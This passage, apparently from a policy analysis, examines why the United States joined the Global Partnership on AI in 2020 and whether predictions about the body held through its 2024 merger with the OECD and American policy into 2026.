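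Kratsios's account should be read with caution because he had an obvious interest in describing the American reversal as the result of successful bargaining. Part of what he said he had secured was also never in dispute, since France and Canada had not proposed that the panel set standards. Wyckoff recalls that some large European governments also wanted limits and insisted "from the outset" on keeping policymaking in places such as the OECD and the European Commission. American officials may have pressed hardest, but the published texts do not show which changes they obtained or which of those changes came after January.

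The OECD's role also doesn't clearly explain why the United States joined when it did. Officials involved in the negotiations said that the United States decided to join only in spring 2020, once it was clear that the OECD would host the secretariat, according to a September 2020 press report excerpted by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2020). But Macron had announced the OECD secretariat in October 2019, and in January 2020 France and Canada were still citing the OECD's support in reply to Parker.

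The two accounts are compatible if the October announcement described a plan that had not yet been agreed. As late as 15 June the OECD (2020) said that it would finalise the hosting arrangements "in the coming days". The OECD's members, which include the United States, normally decide by mutual agreement, so the plan may have become certain partly because Washington accepted it. Wyckoff's recollection suggests this. He writes that the United States supported the hosting arrangement and suggested using the OECD AI Principles as GPAI's foundation.

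Wyckoff's account of the name change is less reliable. He writes that IPAI became GPAI because the United States joined and the administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. But the G7 leaders had used the new name at Biarritz in August 2019, nine months before the United States agreed to join. American objections during the negotiations could still have prompted the change, and Wyckoff was well placed to hear of them. He also dates the Canadian and French presidencies a year too early, so his chronology needs checking against documents from the time.

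The remaining factor, the G7 presidency, cannot have been sufficient, since the United States held it for almost five months before changing its position. Kratsios called the presidency a "critical opportunity" to shape AI. Its main effect was probably to let him and Droegemeier, as chairs of the meeting, present the decision to join as leadership. Biometric Update's *G7 AI partnership seeks standards to support shared values, counter China's influence* called this a "fig leaf" for a government that had spent years leaving international agreements, which is unkind but fair. When the White House later summarised its AI policy, it listed GPAI among the international activities in which the United States was "leading", and mentioned neither its earlier refusal nor the two countries that had proposed the body.

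Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, gave a simpler reason, that it was "better to be inside the tent influencing its efforts than outside". He was not a government official, and his think tank's board included people from large technology companies, but Wyckoff also mentions the wish to influence GPAI. This motive would have grown stronger as the launch approached. An American refusal might have delayed or stopped GPAI while it was only a proposal, but once six G7 governments and several others were ready to proceed, refusing would mainly have meant losing a say in its design.

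### French and Canadian accounts

France and Canada, which had proposed the partnership, described the same events as a success of their own diplomacy. According to the French government's launch text, reposted by Russian Mind, the launch "finalises two years of intensive joint work" by French and Canadian diplomats, and Cédric O led the negotiations that assembled the coalition. The text leaves out the American reversal. It also mentions the involvement of UNESCO, which the United States had left by then. The founders' joint statement does not mention UNESCO.

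In the article circulated by Rijksoverheid, Rémi Quirion, the chief scientist of Quebec, called the American decision to join "great news" but "a bit surprising on the basis of earlier discussions". He thought that the rapid development of AI in China had convinced the United States that it was "better to partner than play on its own". His surprise suggests that the talks had not been moving steadily towards American membership, although Kratsios's account might imply that they had. Sarah Box, a counsellor at the OECD, attributed the delay to the time countries needed to reach "a certain comfort level with the concept".

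Outside observers gave the United States more of the credit for the timing. Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* reported that the panel "finally began to take shape" when the administration dropped its opposition. This understates the earlier work, since France and Canada had settled much of the design by October 2019. But the six had missed their target of early 2020, and the launch followed within three weeks of the American decision.

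The United States joined partly because it had negotiated favourable terms and partly because the administration had changed its mind, though by less than the headlines suggested. The final terms gave it an OECD secretariat, the OECD's principles and a practical programme of work. The administration did not adopt the French view of regulation, but it became willing to sit in a permanent body that two other governments had designed. Negotiation alone does not explain this change, because GPAI's advice would also have been non-binding in January, when Parker still thought the risk too great. By May the administration saw more to gain from joining, most likely because the conflict with China was worsening.

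France and Canada got their institution and kept its two centres of expertise without having to accept the American view of its purpose. At GPAI's first summit in December 2020, Macron said that progress in AI required commitments, changes in behaviour "and sometimes regulation too" (Macron, 2020, *Remarks by President Emmanuel Macron*). In the same speech, he welcomed the United States to GPAI's steering committee.

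## Whether the predictions held after 2020

GPAI ran alongside the OECD's AI programme for four years, until the two combined in July 2024. In that time it grew from 15 members to 29, and its experts did enough work to show what kind of body it had become. The United States has remained a member throughout, under three administrations.

### Restrictive regulation

By late 2023 GPAI had 150 experts in the same four working groups it had started with. Most came from science (56%) or industry (21%), and only 6% from government, according to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023). They delivered 18 projects that year, and their work included advice to governments on buying AI responsibly and workshops on standard contract terms for sharing data and AI models. GPAI (2025) records that 18 of the 33 GPAI experts in the innovation and commercialisation group had an industry background,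 and that the experts paid special attention to small firms in all the group's projects. After ChatGPT appeared, American officials asked the experts for a quick analysis of generative AI, and the experts held a special meeting with member governments in May 2023.

GPAI did not become the heavy-handed regulator that Lynne Parker had feared. The project that came closest to setting rules of conduct concerned Sama, a company in Kenya and Uganda whose workers label data for AI systems. The OECD's *GPAI expert reports from the Working Group on the Future of Work* describes significant improvements in pay, contracts and management after Sama applied a set of principles on working conditions. GPAI had no power to make other companies apply them.

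Influence on legislation is harder to rule out. Inma Martinez, who chaired the experts, wrote in the 2023 report that governments had incorporated some of the experts' work into "Executive Orders and AI directives". Parker had reason to worry about this kind of indirect effect, but Martinez did not name any order or directive, so her claim is difficult to check.

No law or technical standard clearly began in GPAI, but rules on detecting AI-generated content are a possible case. GPAI's experts suggested detection mechanisms for social media in 2023. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Verfassungsblog (2026) criticises the provision for treating detection as a technical problem that companies can fix. GPAI's experts may have contributed to this idea, though the resemblance alone does not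 prove it. The Act as a whole did not begin in GPAI, since the EU published the plans behind it before GPAI launched.

The OECD has had more effect on regulation. The EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system in their laws or policies (de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2025, *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?*). Parker was therefore right that non-binding work by an international body could shape national rules, but this happened mainly through the OECD, which she preferred.

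Parker's prediction did not get a fair test, because the founders narrowed GPAI's tasks after she made it. Under the 2019 plans, GPAI might have pushed harder for regulation. Andrew Wyckoff, a former OECD official, writes in an article for Brookings that experts joined believing they would recommend policy, while governments insisted that they produce practical tools. He thinks this confusion frustrated the experts and led to "a dearth of useful outputs". If he is right, some experts wanted the role that Parker feared, and governments, including the American one, kept them from it.

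GPAI also had little money. To attract members, its founders had suggested that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind, and Wyckoff blames the resulting uncertainty for frequent staff changes. By 2024 each member's contribution to the secretariat was €54,000, which would have raised about €1.6 million a year if all 29 had paid. Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million. France and Canada paid for the Paris and Montreal centres separately, but this made it difficult for other governments to fund the centres and left the two founders in control of most of the substantive work.

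Wyckoff is not a neutral judge, since he used to run the OECD work that competed with GPAI for experts. But de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French think tank Ifri, also describes GPAI's progress as slow. She reports that critics regularly call it unrepresentative and ineffective, partly because its members have made no binding agreements. The administration would have counted the lack of binding agreements in GPAI's favour. CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, is more favourable, suggesting that GPAI may have the strongest government support of any international organisation on AI. This is a judgement about membership more than results, and Wyckoff agrees that the growth in membership was GPAI's clearest success.

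### Duplication and the 2024 merger

The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement that was due to expire in December 2023. The merger began when GPAI's members could not agree on a new one. They extended the existing agreement by six months while a group of 18 members looked for a permanent arrangement. The group offered either a secretariat outside the OECD or a joint partnership with the OECD under GPAI's name. GPAI's executive council chose the partnership in March 2024, and ministers announced it in New Delhi that July.

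GPAI (2024) justified the merger in a concept note, saying it would make the work more efficient, "reducing costs and duplication", and avoid "two separate but overlapping Secretariats". GPAI and the OECD each had a network of AI experts, and the secretariat was to look for gaps and duplication when it combined them. Some overlap is visible in the names of their working groups, since GPAI had one on data governance and the OECD had one on data and privacy.

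The public explanations for the merger were more flattering than the concept note. The OECD (2024) said that the merger would build bridges between research and policy, and did not mention duplication. In GPAI's New Delhi declaration (2024), ministers spoke of "synergies" with the OECD. They also recalled their promise a year earlier to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity", which is hard to reconcile with a merger. The concept note is better evidence of the practical problem, because the secretariat wrote it for governments that had to decide what to pay for.

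It only partly supports Parker's prediction that GPAI would duplicate the OECD's work. The two secretariats overlapped because the founders, with US support, had placed GPAI's inside the OECD. Much of the duplication also arose because the OECD took over practical work that GPAI was supposed to do. Wyckoff writes that when GPAI produced little, the OECD "filled the vacuum" with work such as a scheme for classifying AI systems, a project to track AI incidents and a collection of tools for problems like biased training data.

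The administration had also worried that GPAI would conflict with the OECD's principles, but this did not happen. Every member of either body had already accepted those principles or a word-for-word copy of them, which made the merger much easier.

GPAI also brought in governments from outside the OECD. The merged partnership began with 44 countries, six of them outside the OECD, including India, Brazil and Singapore. All have an equal say, and those that do not already contribute to the OECD's budget pay €20,000 a year. France and Canada had already recruited the non-OECD countries through GPAI, though an OECD committee might have recruited them without it.

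The merger brought GPAI closer to policymaking than it was when the United States joined. Its main working body, the plenary, discusses AI governance and can approve "guidance documents and frameworks". Wyckoff expects this to let GPAI contribute directly to the OECD's policy recommendations. But the plenary decides by consensus, so the United States can block anything it considers too restrictive. The members agreed to these terms while Joe Biden was president and the United States sat on GPAI's steering committee.

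### China

No evidence has emerged that GPAI changed Chinese technical standards or reduced Chinese exports of AI. In 2020, Kratsios complained that Chinese companies were shaping surveillance standards. The second Trump administration repeated the complaint in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, so it evidently still saw a problem after five years of American membership in GPAI.

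According to de Roucy-Rochegonde, China has remained active in standards bodies, especially the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the results of China's investment in standards as mixed. GPAI could deserve some credit for the mixed results if its members had coordinated their positions at the ITU, but neither analysis mentions such coordination.

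The more modest hope was that GPAI would form a coalition without China. It did, and China is still not a member. But China has been gathering its own partners. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. GPAI's membership also became less clearly democratic when Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, joined in February 2026. New members need the consent of all existing ones, so the United States did not block Saudi Arabia's entry.

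In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a non-binding agreement on securing supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths that is better suited than GPAI to competition with China. It had 24 signatories after its second summit in June 2026. Pax Silica resembles the Prague recommendations on 5G much more closely than GPAI does, although Kratsios had compared GPAI to them.

### American policy since 2025

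Trump returned to office in January 2025, and Kratsios became director of OSTP. That June the G7 leaders, meeting under Canada's presidency, promised to help small and medium-sized companies adopt AI and to work with "international partners, like the Global Partnership on AI". They also planned to involve GPAI's members in efforts to build trust in AI. The mention was favorable but minor, and it gave GPAI the kind of practical task the first Trump administration had wanted for it.

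Kratsios took a much harder line at the United Nations in September, saying that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). At the AI summit in New Delhi the following February, he shortened this to "We totally reject global governance of AI". He argued in the full speech that AI governance "must be local" and that too many international forums, including the UN's new dialogue on AI, maintained an atmosphere of fear (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He offered other countries American technology, help with financing it and volunteers to help them use it. He did not mention GPAI, whose council met alongside the summit.

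The United States remains a member of GPAI. In July 2026 the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* listed it among 46 member countries, along with the European Union. That January, Trump had ordered federal agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations. The list, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), includes the IPCC, the original model for the AI panel, but neither GPAI nor the OECD. Trump said that his review was continuing.

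Continued U.S. membership in GPAI is only weak evidence of support. The OECD's core budget now pays for most of GPAI's secretariat, so the United States owes no separate fee and would save little by leaving. Membership also doesn't show how active American officials are.

CSIS sees a break with Trump's first term, when the United States endorsed the OECD AI Principles and helped to found GPAI. But in September 2025 Kratsios said he was rejecting centralised control, which GPAI does not have. In a statement at the UN that year, the United States likewise opposed global control of AI but said it was ready to "engage with countries to foster innovation". Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, made a similar distinction in June 2026. Nextgov reports that he was highly sceptical of "supranational bodies in the business of governance" but saw potential benefits in coordinating on cyberattacks,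 risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He added that the administration had not yet decided how to proceed.

The American position on rule-making has hardly changed. In 2020 Kratsios accepted GPAI on the understanding that it would not set standards or make policy, which is consistent with rejecting global governance in 2026. American officials have continued to take part in non-binding talks. The United States and China were among more than 90 countries that signed the New Delhi summit's declaration, which recognised international cooperation, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. In July 2026 an OSTP adviser spoke at the UN dialogue that Kratsios had criticised.

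However, the administration has become less willing to support non-binding cooperation. It declined to sign the non-binding declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In New Delhi, Kratsios advised other countries against joining "purely symbolic" efforts, a criticism that could apply to many advisory bodies. The AI Action Plan also criticised "vague 'codes of conduct'", and part of GPAI's current work is to encourage companies to report on how they follow a voluntary code that the G7 adopted in 2023. The rest of its work, as GPAI (2026) described it after the New Delhi meeting, is mostly uncontroversial, such as tracking national policies, collecting data on computing capacity and studying AI in agriculture.

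The American vote in February 2026 against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI is the hardest decision to explain as opposition to rules alone, because the panel cannot make rules. According to Tanner and colleagues, when the panel presented its first report that July, its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. American officials could not have known this when they voted, but they knew that the panel was advisory and that it belonged to the United Nations, where China has a say. The United States does not have to deal with China in GPAI, where it works from principles it helped to write and can block decisions.
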